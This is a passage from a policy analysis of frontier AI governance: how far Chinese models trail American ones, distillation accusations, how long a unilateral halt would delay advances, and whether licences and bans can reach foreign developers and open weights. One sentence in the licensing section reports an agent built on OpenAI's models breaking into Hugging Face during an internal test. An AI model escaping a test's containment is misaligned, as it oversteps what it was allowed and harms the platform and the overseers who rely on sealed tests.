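| House Homeland Security Committee, November | Zhipu's newest model and Mythos Preview, building exploits | 5 months |

### What followers take from leaders

All these lags are for developers who had someone to follow. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would lose some of what now helps them keep up. How much they would lose depends partly on whether they copy American models, as they have been accused of doing.

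Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can give a developer worked solutions that would be expensive to commission from people. Companies routinely distill their own models. According to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, the House committees accept that distillation can be legitimate but object to doing it through fraudulent accounts or proxy networks, or in breach of a provider's terms.

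The accusations have grown. According to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, the select committee found it "highly likely" in April 2025 that DeepSeek had used unlawful techniques to copy from American models. The November 2026 report claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It cites federal investigations in which officials found Chinese developers collecting outputs through proxies and false accounts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These accounts are good evidence that copying happened, but they do little to establish how much it contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model again without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do.

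DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. Its researchers wrote that its R1 model had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though they accepted that their web data probably contained some AI-written text. They were replying to reviewers of the R1 paper, and *Nature* published the replies with the paper in September 2025. The denial does not cover DeepSeek's later models.

Zhipu has explained its recent progress without addressing the charge. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. The company attributes all the improvement to synthetic training environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. If that is right, Zhipu improved its model by 50 per cent on its own programming benchmark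 in two months, using a method that does not require answers from anyone else's model. But Zhipu chose the benchmark, and outsiders cannot see whether it used an American model to help build the training environments.

American politicians usually raise distillation as a reason to be tougher on China. But at a House hearing in April 2025 (Hendrix and Lennett 2025, *Transcript*), the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte called it a "silver lining" that DeepSeek had reportedly distilled OpenAI's models, because he said this showed that Chinese AI still relied on American innovation. Supporters of a halt can also cite this reliance, since it implies that Chinese developers would slow down too if American ones stopped.

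Foreign developers would not slow down at once. A ban on training new models would leave existing ones on sale unless the law also withdrew them, and foreign developers could keep training their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, could bring them most of the way to the level of the best existing domestic models. It would help much less beyond that point, because a model trained on another model's answers learns to do little that the original could not.

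Kimi K3's uneven results fit this account. It nearly matched American models on a general index but was far behind in writing exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* suggests in its headline that distillation may be the reason. The gap may arise because American providers refuse many requests for attack code, so anyone who copies their models' answers gets few examples of it. But a developer that tuned its model for popular public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without copying anything.

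Published research is a second source of help for foreign developers, and a halt would hardly affect it. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that no law can withdraw. Leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their models, so followers already work without many of their newest methods. Ideas and models also flow from foreign developers to American ones. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, told the House committees that it had built its main model on a base model from Moonshot.

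Leaders also show followers which directions are worth pursuing. American companies pioneered reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and Obernolte described R1 as the first from outside the United States. DeepSeek knew such a model was worth building because OpenAI was already selling one. A follower in that position can skip many of the experiments that would have failed. After an American halt, Chinese developers would have to run those experiments themselves. This seems the best reason to expect their progress to slow once they pass the level where American companies stopped, but nobody has measured the effect, and measuring it would be hard while American companies stay ahead.

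Some effects of a halt would speed up foreign developers. The House committees complain that American data-labelling companies, which pay people to write and check training examples, also supply Chinese developers. If American laboratories stopped buying, those companies would have spare capacity and a reason to lower their prices. Investors and researchers might also turn to foreign laboratories, though access to advanced chips would limit what those laboratories could do with the extra money.

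### How long would a halt delay the next advance?

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year on Epoch's index and foreign models trail it by 5 points. That growth rate is close to recent experience, since OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. The 5-point gap is an assumption, and it is smaller than the 8-point gap Epoch measured.

If domestic development stops, foreign developers need to gain 5 points to reach the level where it stopped. That takes 4 months at 15 points a year, or 8 months at half that pace.

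A more capable system, 15 points above the frozen frontier, would have arrived in 12 months if domestic laboratories had kept going. Foreign developers need 20 points to reach it. They get there in 16 months at full pace and in 32 at half pace. In general,

delay = (g + x) / f − x / r

where g is the gap, x is how far the new level lies above the frozen frontier, and f and r are the foreign and domestic rates of progress in points per month. The first term is when foreign developers reach the level, and the second is when domestic ones would have.

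| Foreign pace (points a year) | Matches the frozen frontier | Reaches 15 points above it | Delay caused by the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 months | 12 months | None |
| 15 | 4 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 7.5 | 8 months | 32 months | 20 months |
| 3.75 | 16 months | 64 months | 52 months |

If foreign developers keep up the full pace, f equals r, and the halt delays every later advance by the original lag, g / r, or 4 months. At half that pace, the delay grows with x. Foreign laboratories would need 56 months to reach a level 30 points above the frozen frontier, which domestic laboratories would have reached in 24 months, so the delay is 32 months.

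In the top row, foreign developers speed up by a third because they pick up the money, staff and customers that domestic laboratories lost. This cancels the delay, and if they sped up any more, the halt would make the dangerous system arrive sooner. With Epoch's gap of 8 points, the dates move back somewhat. Foreign developers would match the frozen frontier in about 6 months and reach the higher level in about 18 at full pace, or in about 13 and 37 months at half pace.

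Foreign developers probably won't keep the same pace for the whole period. If they can copy existing models but must make further advances themselves, they might cover the first 5 points at full pace and the next 15 at half pace, which would take 4 months plus 24, or 28 in all. Of these cases, this one fits the evidence on distillation best, although the half-pace figure is a guess.

Past scores are only a limited help in replacing that guess. Epoch's scores for DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 and Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 imply a gain of about 10 points a year. But each score is uncertain by several points, so a rate measured over eleven months is quite uncertain too. Chinese developers could also study, and perhaps copy, a series of new American models during those months.

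The calculation also starts from the best public model. Laboratories usually have better ones in testing, so a halt would freeze domestic work at a higher level than the index shows. Mythos Preview's jump in hacking also shows that one skill can improve faster than the rest, so a model can gain a dangerous ability before it reaches a particular overall score.

### The argument over stopping alone

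Opponents of a unilateral halt, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, say it would give up the lead. Politicians and companies use a milder version of the argument against regulation in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Vice President Vance's 2025 claim in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

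The opponents are almost certainly right that the domestic lead would not last. Even at a quarter of full pace, foreign developers in the example would catch up in 16 months. A permanent halt would preserve the lead only if they barely advanced, and there is no evidence of that in the 2026 measurements.

Some opponents go further and argue that a halt would do nothing for safety, because China would build the same systems anyway. This argument requires a much higher estimate of foreign progress, with developers keeping close to the full pace even without a leader to follow. It is also in tension with the House committees' view that much of China's progress comes from American models. If the committees are right, a halt would slow Chinese developers, at least once they had caught up.

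Supporters of acting alone say that it buys time, slows followers and makes an agreement possible. Buying time is the least demanding claim. A halt delays the next advance by 4 months in the example even if foreign developers lose no speed at all, although governments and software companies could do only so much in 4 months. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare for abilities that will soon be freely available, and a halt would extend it only if followers slowed down. For a delay of a year or more, foreign pace would have to fall by about a third. (At 10 points a year, foreign developers reach the higher level in 24 months instead of the 12 that domestic ones would have needed.)

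An agreement also depends on foreign developers advancing slowly, because treaties take time. The Montreal Protocol took about a decade to become nearly universal. An AI agreement could begin with just the United States and China, but even two governments would struggle to settle inspections and penalties in 4 months, though 20 months would give them a chance.

Besides pace, a rival's reaction to a halt also matters. Supporters expect a halt to show that the leader is serious and to calm a rival that fears being left behind. Opponents can answer that a country that has already stopped has nothing left to offer in exchange. Both arguments are plausible, and the measured gaps do not show which is right.

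A government could try to limit the risk by planning to resume work if foreign models came within a set distance of domestic ones. It would need to notice their progress in time, but CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 after their developers had released them, and a foreign army would not release its model at all. Restarting would also take months if the staff had found other jobs. The lead is only 4 to 8 months to begin with, so it could easily disappear before domestic work resumed.

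The effect of foreign progress on the case for a halt depends on what the halt is for. A government that fears a rival's power will care most about when foreign developers catch up. One that fears the system itself, as Sanders and Casar do in their bill against superintelligence, will care about when anyone builds it. If foreign developers advance at half pace, the first government loses its lead after 8 months, while the second gains an extra 20 months before the system is built.

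The second government also has to consider who would build the system. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did and never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. If a later system had weaker safeguards than an earlier one, it might be no improvement.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by law professor Gilad Abiri, challenges the race argument on different grounds. It calls the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to the paper, this belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules seriously slow developers down, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. The paper disputes all three premises.

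Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. That gap measures performance rather than time, and CAISI still found an eight-month lag in 2026. But even eight months is a short lead to gain by permanently giving up safety rules. The same argument also counts against a halt, because if followers catch up in months, they would soon match a frozen frontier. However, Abiri's evidence covers how fast followers catch up with a leader that is still advancing, so it doesn't show how fast they would advance after the leader stopped.

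He disputes the second premise by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though he admits that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. The argument may hold for licensing, but it doesn't help supporters of a halt, because a ban on frontier training stops that training however clearly the law is written.

The third premise matters more to them. Abiri argues that racing without rules spreads tools for hacking and for making biological weapons, and ends with countries competing to deploy systems that nobody can control. If the resulting system would be as dangerous to its builder as to everyone else, a country gains nothing by building it first and loses far less by surrendering the lead than opponents of a halt suppose. This reasoning does not depend on how fast foreign developers advance, but it does require that the system endanger its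 builder as much as everyone else. If a model merely made its owner's army or spies more effective, it would be worth having first, and a country that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage as soon as a rival had one.

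## Can a licence bind suppliers outside the country?

A country that licenses frontier AI work gives up less than one that halts it, because the work can continue under conditions. It must still decide who needs a licence, and whether that can include foreign companies depends on which activity requires one: training a model, offering it to customers or using it.

### Training, offering or using

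A foreign developer could train a model above the legal threshold without having an office, staff or bank account in the restricting country. It could still sell access to the model over the internet and let anyone download the weights for free.

If the duty applies to training, a foreign developer has done everything in its own country and under that country's law. The restricting country could make such training a crime wherever it happens, but its police cannot make arrests abroad, and extradition treaties normally require that the act be a crime in both countries. Executives who travel run more risk. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of American prosecutors, and she spent almost three years fighting extradition. Otherwise, the restricting country can enforce a training licence mainly against people at home who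 help the developer, such as an investor or a cloud company that rents it chips. Britain took this approach to pirate radio ships, punishing their suppliers and advertisers on land.

If a country requires a licence to offer a model to customers there, part of the regulated act takes place in that country even when the developer is abroad. The regulator can then fine the developer and order app stores, payment companies and internet providers to stop serving the developer. But courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so the regulator can usually collect only from what the developer owns or earns within its reach.

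If the duty applies to using a model, it falls on the hospital, bank or programmer running it, not on the foreign developer. These users are all within the country's jurisdiction. Inspectors can check organisations, though not every laptop.

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition built on photographs collected from the web, shows how differently these designs work. The Dutch data protection authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. France had fined the company 20 million euros in 2022, then added 5.2 million because it received no proof that Clearview had complied. Sweden's regulator instead fined a user, the Swedish police, 2.5 million kronor in 2021. That was less than a hundredth of the Dutch fine, but the police were in Sweden and subject to the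 regulator's authority.

| Duty attaches to | Is the foreign developer bound? | Who can be punished in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Only if the law claims worldwide reach | Domestic investors, cloud companies and staff who help; executives who travel |
| Offering | Yes, if it offers the model to residents | The developer, up to what it owns or earns there; local resellers and hosts if the law names them |
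| Use | No | Organisations and, less often, individuals who run the model |

A law can combine all three. But the lower two rows do little to stop leakage in development, because a foreign laboratory can train a model without offering it to the regulating country's residents.

### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, but excludes research and development before that point. The Act does not require a licence to train or release these models, but developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, its developer must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

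The Act still applies to a model that is given away. A supplier makes a product available by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Commission guidelines from July 2025 list uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. The imaginary developer is therefore covered for both its paid service and its free download.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative, a person or company acting under a written mandate, checks that the required documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.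 Regulators can't fine the representative in the developer's place, because the penalties for general-purpose models fall on the developer, and a developer that ignores the rest of the Act can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative.

Developers of open-weight models need not appoint a representative or prepare most of the technical documentation if they publish the weights and information about the architecture under a free licence. They still have the copyright and training-data duties. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so on paper a Chinese company that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the same duties as an American company selling a closed one.

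The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 100 million euros could be fined 15 per cent of its turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

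A recall works for a hosted model because the provider can switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Act gives regulators few other parties to act against. Its duties for importers and distributors concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models as such. Someone who runs a model at home for private purposes has no duties as a deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

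The Commission's guidelines close one gap. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution but a European company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the European company counts as the model's provider. It then takes on duties it may be unable to fulfil, since it did not train the model and may know little about the data. This gives an established company a strong reason to choose another model.

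### The American bills

Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. Democrats will control it from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to a pure release licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills would rely on independent organisations to check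 the models.

The draft SAFE AI Act would regulate more of the development process. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or how many resources go into them. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the bill would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If foreign developers remained four to eight months behind American ones, as they were in 2026, they would by then have passed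 the level American developers had reached when the law was signed.

How far such bills reach abroad depends largely on their definitions. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. It defines deploying a model as making it available in that commerce to someone else for use, modification or copying, which would include publishing its weights. Neither definition mentions nationality, so a Chinese company with American subscribers seems to be covered.

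American courts may read such words narrowly. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court confirmed that federal laws apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), it held that American trademark law covered foreign companies only for their use of the disputed trademarks in American commerce. By the same reasoning, a court would probably accept that the FRONTIER Act applies when a foreign company offers a model to Americans, but not when it only trains one abroad.

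The FRONTIER Act's thresholds could also exempt foreign developers. Under the July text, only "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, have to publish and follow a safety framework. The requirement for independent assessment starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only spending in interstate or foreign commerce counts, and a foreign laboratory could argue that salaries it pays at home to citizens of its own country do not count. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the final definitions may differ.

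The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary. It would punish attempts to get round the ban with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. That penalty could mean dissolution for a company founded in Delaware, but the United States cannot dissolve a company founded under Chinese law, although it could shut the company out of American business. The sponsors seem to recognise this limit, since they rely on treaties and export controls for the rest of the world. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

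The table is based on the July text of FRONTIER and on the published summaries of the other three bills.

| Bill | Duty attaches to | Foreign models | Importers and hosts | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Release | Not mentioned; covered if "release" includes offers from abroad | No duty mentioned | No duty mentioned |
| SAFE (draft) | Development, internal use and release | Not mentioned; evaluators could enter a foreign laboratory only with its consent | No duty mentioned | No duty mentioned |
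| FRONTIER (July) | Training and deployment, above size thresholds | Covered by the definitions if offered to Americans | Not in the definition of a developer, which requires having trained a model | Not in the definition of a developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence | Development and deployment | Covered by "any person or entity"; hard to enforce abroad | Only if hosting counts as deployment or circumvention | Only if use counts as deployment |

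None of these four bills, as described, puts a clear duty on an American company that hosts or resells a foreign model. Two other proposals come closer. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would prohibit deployment of a covered model, including open-source release, unless the developer complied, with a penalty of at least a million dollars a day. Whether a model could be deployed would therefore still depend on what its developer does. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists another Hawley bill that would ban imports of AI technology from China. That bill would bind the American importer.

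A country can also require AI companies themselves to hold a licence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which any "AI company in this country" would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Companies worth a billion dollars or more would need approval from Congress. The framework does not define an AI company. If the definition depended on having a business in the United States, it would exclude a developer with no office there, and an American competitor could avoid the requirement by moving its headquarters abroad.

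### Approval without a statute

The United States already had something like a release licence in 2026, though no statute required one. Roll Call reported that by June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's approach.

The reviews were voluntary, but the export-control letter to Anthropic that month gave developers a strong reason to cooperate, since the government dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. In September the heads of the leading American companies signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits and that AP describes as largely voluntary. By December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire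 the external auditors.

Officials can act quickly under this system because they do not have to write regulations first. Without regulations, however, a developer has no published standard to meet and may find it hard to challenge a refusal. The system also works only on companies that need the American government's goodwill. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they gave officials no leverage over Zhipu when it published GLM-5.2 the day after the letter to Anthropic. The approval system covered the strongest models of mid-2026, since those were American, but not their weaker foreign substitutes.

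### The argument over licensing

Whether a licence can bind foreign suppliers is part of an older debate about whether governments should license AI at all. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier AI and suggested licensing as one way to enforce them, at release and potentially also before training. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly once they are out, so a regulator who waits for harm may act too late.

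In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a licence could not keep models from people who ignored the law, because the knowledge needed to train them was already widespread and the cost was falling. They also expected licensing to leave fewer companies in the market. If thousands of products then ran on the same model, one flaw in it would affect all of them.

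Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer, whose safety nobody can guarantee without knowing what people will do with it, so he wanted governments to regulate uses. He worried more that licensing would give large companies and governments full access to the strongest models while everyone else got a restricted product. He thought the resulting difference in power could be more dangerous than open release.

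The best later evidence for licences that apply before a model's release is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's models broke in during an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. A release licence would not have applied. A licence with conditions on testing might have helped, but only if the regulator had thought to ask how well the test was sealed off. The breach gives little support for licensing training, because the failure lay in how OpenAI ran the models after they were trained.

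Narayanan and Kapoor were right that capable models would spread. No licence on American developers could have prevented the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor have been less right about the frontier, where a few very large companies still train the leading models in data centres that are hard to hide. A development licence is therefore more practical for the newest models than they suggested, although it works only for the months until an unlicensed developer catches up.

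Their worry about concentration, and Howard's, looks better founded after June 2026. The letter to Anthropic cut off everyone's access to two models, and only approved American institutions got the stronger one back. This is close to the divided access Howard predicted, but a government and a cautious company produced it without a licensing law, so the lack of such a law offers little protection against it. However, the ability to build exploits has spread to downloadable models, which counts against Howard's preference for openness, because rules on use do little to restrain a criminal who runs the model privately.

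Large developers' support for licensing has added to suspicion about whom it would benefit. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before opinion shifted towards published safety frameworks. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed risk assessments before training and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). A company could make such a proposal because it fears its product or because it wants to keep out competitors, and the details help to show which. For example, the FRONTIER Act's size thresholds put the heaviest duties on the largest companies, whereas an established company trying to keep out small competitors would design the opposite.

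Foreign supply complicates Amodei's plan. He rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. That is between a quarter and three quarters of the American lead of four to eight months. The real loss would be smaller if developers used the wait for other necessary work, and larger if every generation of models had to wait and foreign developers did not. Senator Schiff, by contrast, treats competition as a reason for binding rules. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his view that a global "collective action problem" makes voluntary rules unworkable. That is a good argument for binding American companies, which otherwise race each other, but American law does not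 solve the same problem between countries.

### Losing the market

A foreign developer that cannot be arrested or fined can still be shut out. How much this threat achieves depends on what the developer has to lose. Suppose that complying costs C, the profit from the market is worth P, the fine is F and the developer's assets within reach are A. Complying then costs C, leaving the market costs P, and ignoring the rule costs at most

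P + min(F, A)

because a regulator can take away the market and collect whichever is smaller, the fine or the assets.

Suppose a hosted service makes 40 million euros from the EU market, has 5 million in European bank accounts and would spend 10 million on compliance. Leaving would cost it 40 million and defiance up to 45 million, so it complies. For a laboratory that publishes free weights and has no European business, P and A are both zero. Defiance costs it nothing, so even a compliance bill of 100,000 euros is too high. Raising the fine tenfold would change neither result. (The figures are illustrative.)

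Companies have behaved roughly this way. OpenAI answered the Italian data protection authority's complaints within four weeks in 2023 and regained its users there. When the same authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Most large American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, while the leading Chinese laboratories did not appear on the Commission's published list of signatories. Meta refused to sign despite earning a great deal in Europe, so revenue does not fully explain who signed. Signing is voluntary, and a company can comply with the law in other ways.

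Most important developers earn something abroad. Zhipu and Moonshot sell hosted access to models they also give away, and an investor may value them partly for the foreign customers they could win. Such a company might publish its evaluations or appoint a representative to keep a large market open. The threat of losing access fails completely only against developers that want no customers in that market, such as a foreign army, a criminal group or a laboratory that publishes for prestige.

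Some American proposals make this weakness worse by using revenue to decide who is covered. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to 20 million dollars a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers an operator only if it earned at least 500 million dollars from the system in the previous year. A model given away for free earns nothing, so it would fall outside the Act however capable it is. The threshold is presumably meant to spare small companies, but it also excludes the supplier that would be hardest to control with a shutdown order.

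Companies that do want to sell in the market can design their products and businesses to avoid the duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper sorts such conduct by three questions about the EU AI Act: whether the Act covers the activity, whether the activity qualifies for an exemption and whether it falls into a more strictly regulated category.

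Meta stayed out of scope in September 2024 by withholding the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. It had earlier cited the unpredictability of European regulation. The licence still let European consumers use products that others had built with those models. A developer might instead seek an exemption by publishing its weights under a free licence, which would avoid most of the paperwork provided the model stays below the systemic-risk threshold.

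That line depends mainly on compute, so a developer can also design a model to stay under it. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek had good reasons to use little compute that were unrelated to European law, mainly its limited supply of chips, and its later models have probably used more. But the calculation shows that a strong model for its time could fall below both thresholds. Distillation can lower the count further, because the July text of FRONTIER counts the compute a developer uses on its own model and does not mention the compute another company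 used to train the model it copied.

Regulators can respond by judging models on their capabilities. The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, so staying below it is a less reliable way to avoid the rules. A better definition makes little difference to a supplier that wants nothing from the market. Regulators can then reach only the local companies that host the weights, build them into products or run them.

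## Can a country keep out published model weights?

Since 2025 American officials have been considering how to regulate domestic companies that store, run or build products on Chinese open-weight models. By late 2026 they had discussed almost every available measure.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The Chinese share was therefore between 30 and 60 per cent. In October, the three most-used models on the service were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times.

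The House committees that investigated American use of these models warned in November that router data could "drastically understate" it, because OpenRouter's records don't include companies that run a model on their own machines. But the records also leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which makes the Chinese share look too large. Shares of spending also differ from shares of tokens, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If every closed model in the August figures had cost 30 times as much as the open ones, the open models' 60 per cent of tokens would have accounted for only about 5 per cent of spending (60 ÷ (60 + 40 × 30)).

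Downloads capture some of the private use that OpenRouter misses. Over one year, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security. However, this figure covers users worldwide and counts copies rather than use. One company may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while another may download it once and serve a million customers.

The committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent, although it says its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". The food-delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi, and Anysphere built its programming model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Chinese models are clearly in wide use among American software companies, but three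 examples can't show how common the practice is, and nobody knows how many of them use one. The start-up investor Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network and found that nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products, but that figure includes models from every country.

### From the repository to the product

Suppose an American insurer wants a chatbot to answer questions about claims, and its software supplier builds one on a Chinese model. The supplier can get the weights from a public repository. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). A law could require Hugging Face to remove such models, and an official could search the site to check, but anyone can upload a copy under another name, and the site already held more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes). Alibaba also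 runs a repository, ModelScope, in China.

Stopping the download itself would be harder. A model with 700 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.2, takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A fast office connection of one gigabit a second can transfer that in about an hour and a half. The file also fits on a portable drive, and the supplier needs to obtain it only once.

The supplier may prefer to pay an American cloud company that already runs the model. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. A rule could forbid these hosts from offering certain models, or require them to test the models first and keep records of their customers. An inspector could read a host's catalogue, buy access as a customer and compare the answers with those of the original model. There are few large hosts, and each has assets in the country, a legal department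 and other business to protect, so a fine would be easy to collect. By contrast, a cloud company that only rents out machines normally doesn't look at what its customers run on them.

If the supplier runs a downloaded model on its own server, the government has much less to observe. Federal agencies have blocked DeepSeek's hosted service by watching network traffic. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the Department of Agriculture caught and stopped one attempt to reach it in the first half of 2025, while the Transportation Department at first had trouble blocking all of the service's web addresses. A downloaded model can run without an outside connection, so this monitoring would not find it. An inspector would need an audit, purchase records or an employee willing to talk.

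Hardware limits who can run the largest models. The weights of a 700-gigabyte model would fill the memory of five Nvidia H200 chips, so running it requires a specialised server. But a 30-billion-parameter model, with its numbers rounded to half a byte each, takes up only 15 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make it simple to set up. Companies struggle to enforce bans on AI tools even among their own staff. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, cited by Gomes, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

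Customers who use an insurer's chatbot see only the insurer's name. A rule could require the insurer to publish which model it uses and to demand a written guarantee from its supplier. Customers could not check the published name by asking the chatbot, because models often misidentify themselves, particularly after training on text that other models wrote. The government would therefore depend on the supplier's records, and the insurer may not know which model the supplier used.

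### Why a renamed copy is hard to trace

The supplier will probably train the model further on insurance documents before selling it, and companies commonly give the result a new name. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China compare this with Huawei's equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, because it can pass into other products without any label of origin.

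DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a different code. DoorDash can therefore use hashes to confirm that a file is exactly the one Moonshot published, but not to identify a copy that someone has trained further.

An investigator who has both sets of weights can do better by comparing the numbers directly. Treat each model's weights as one long list, w for the original and v for the suspected copy. Their similarity is

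w · v / (|w| |v|)

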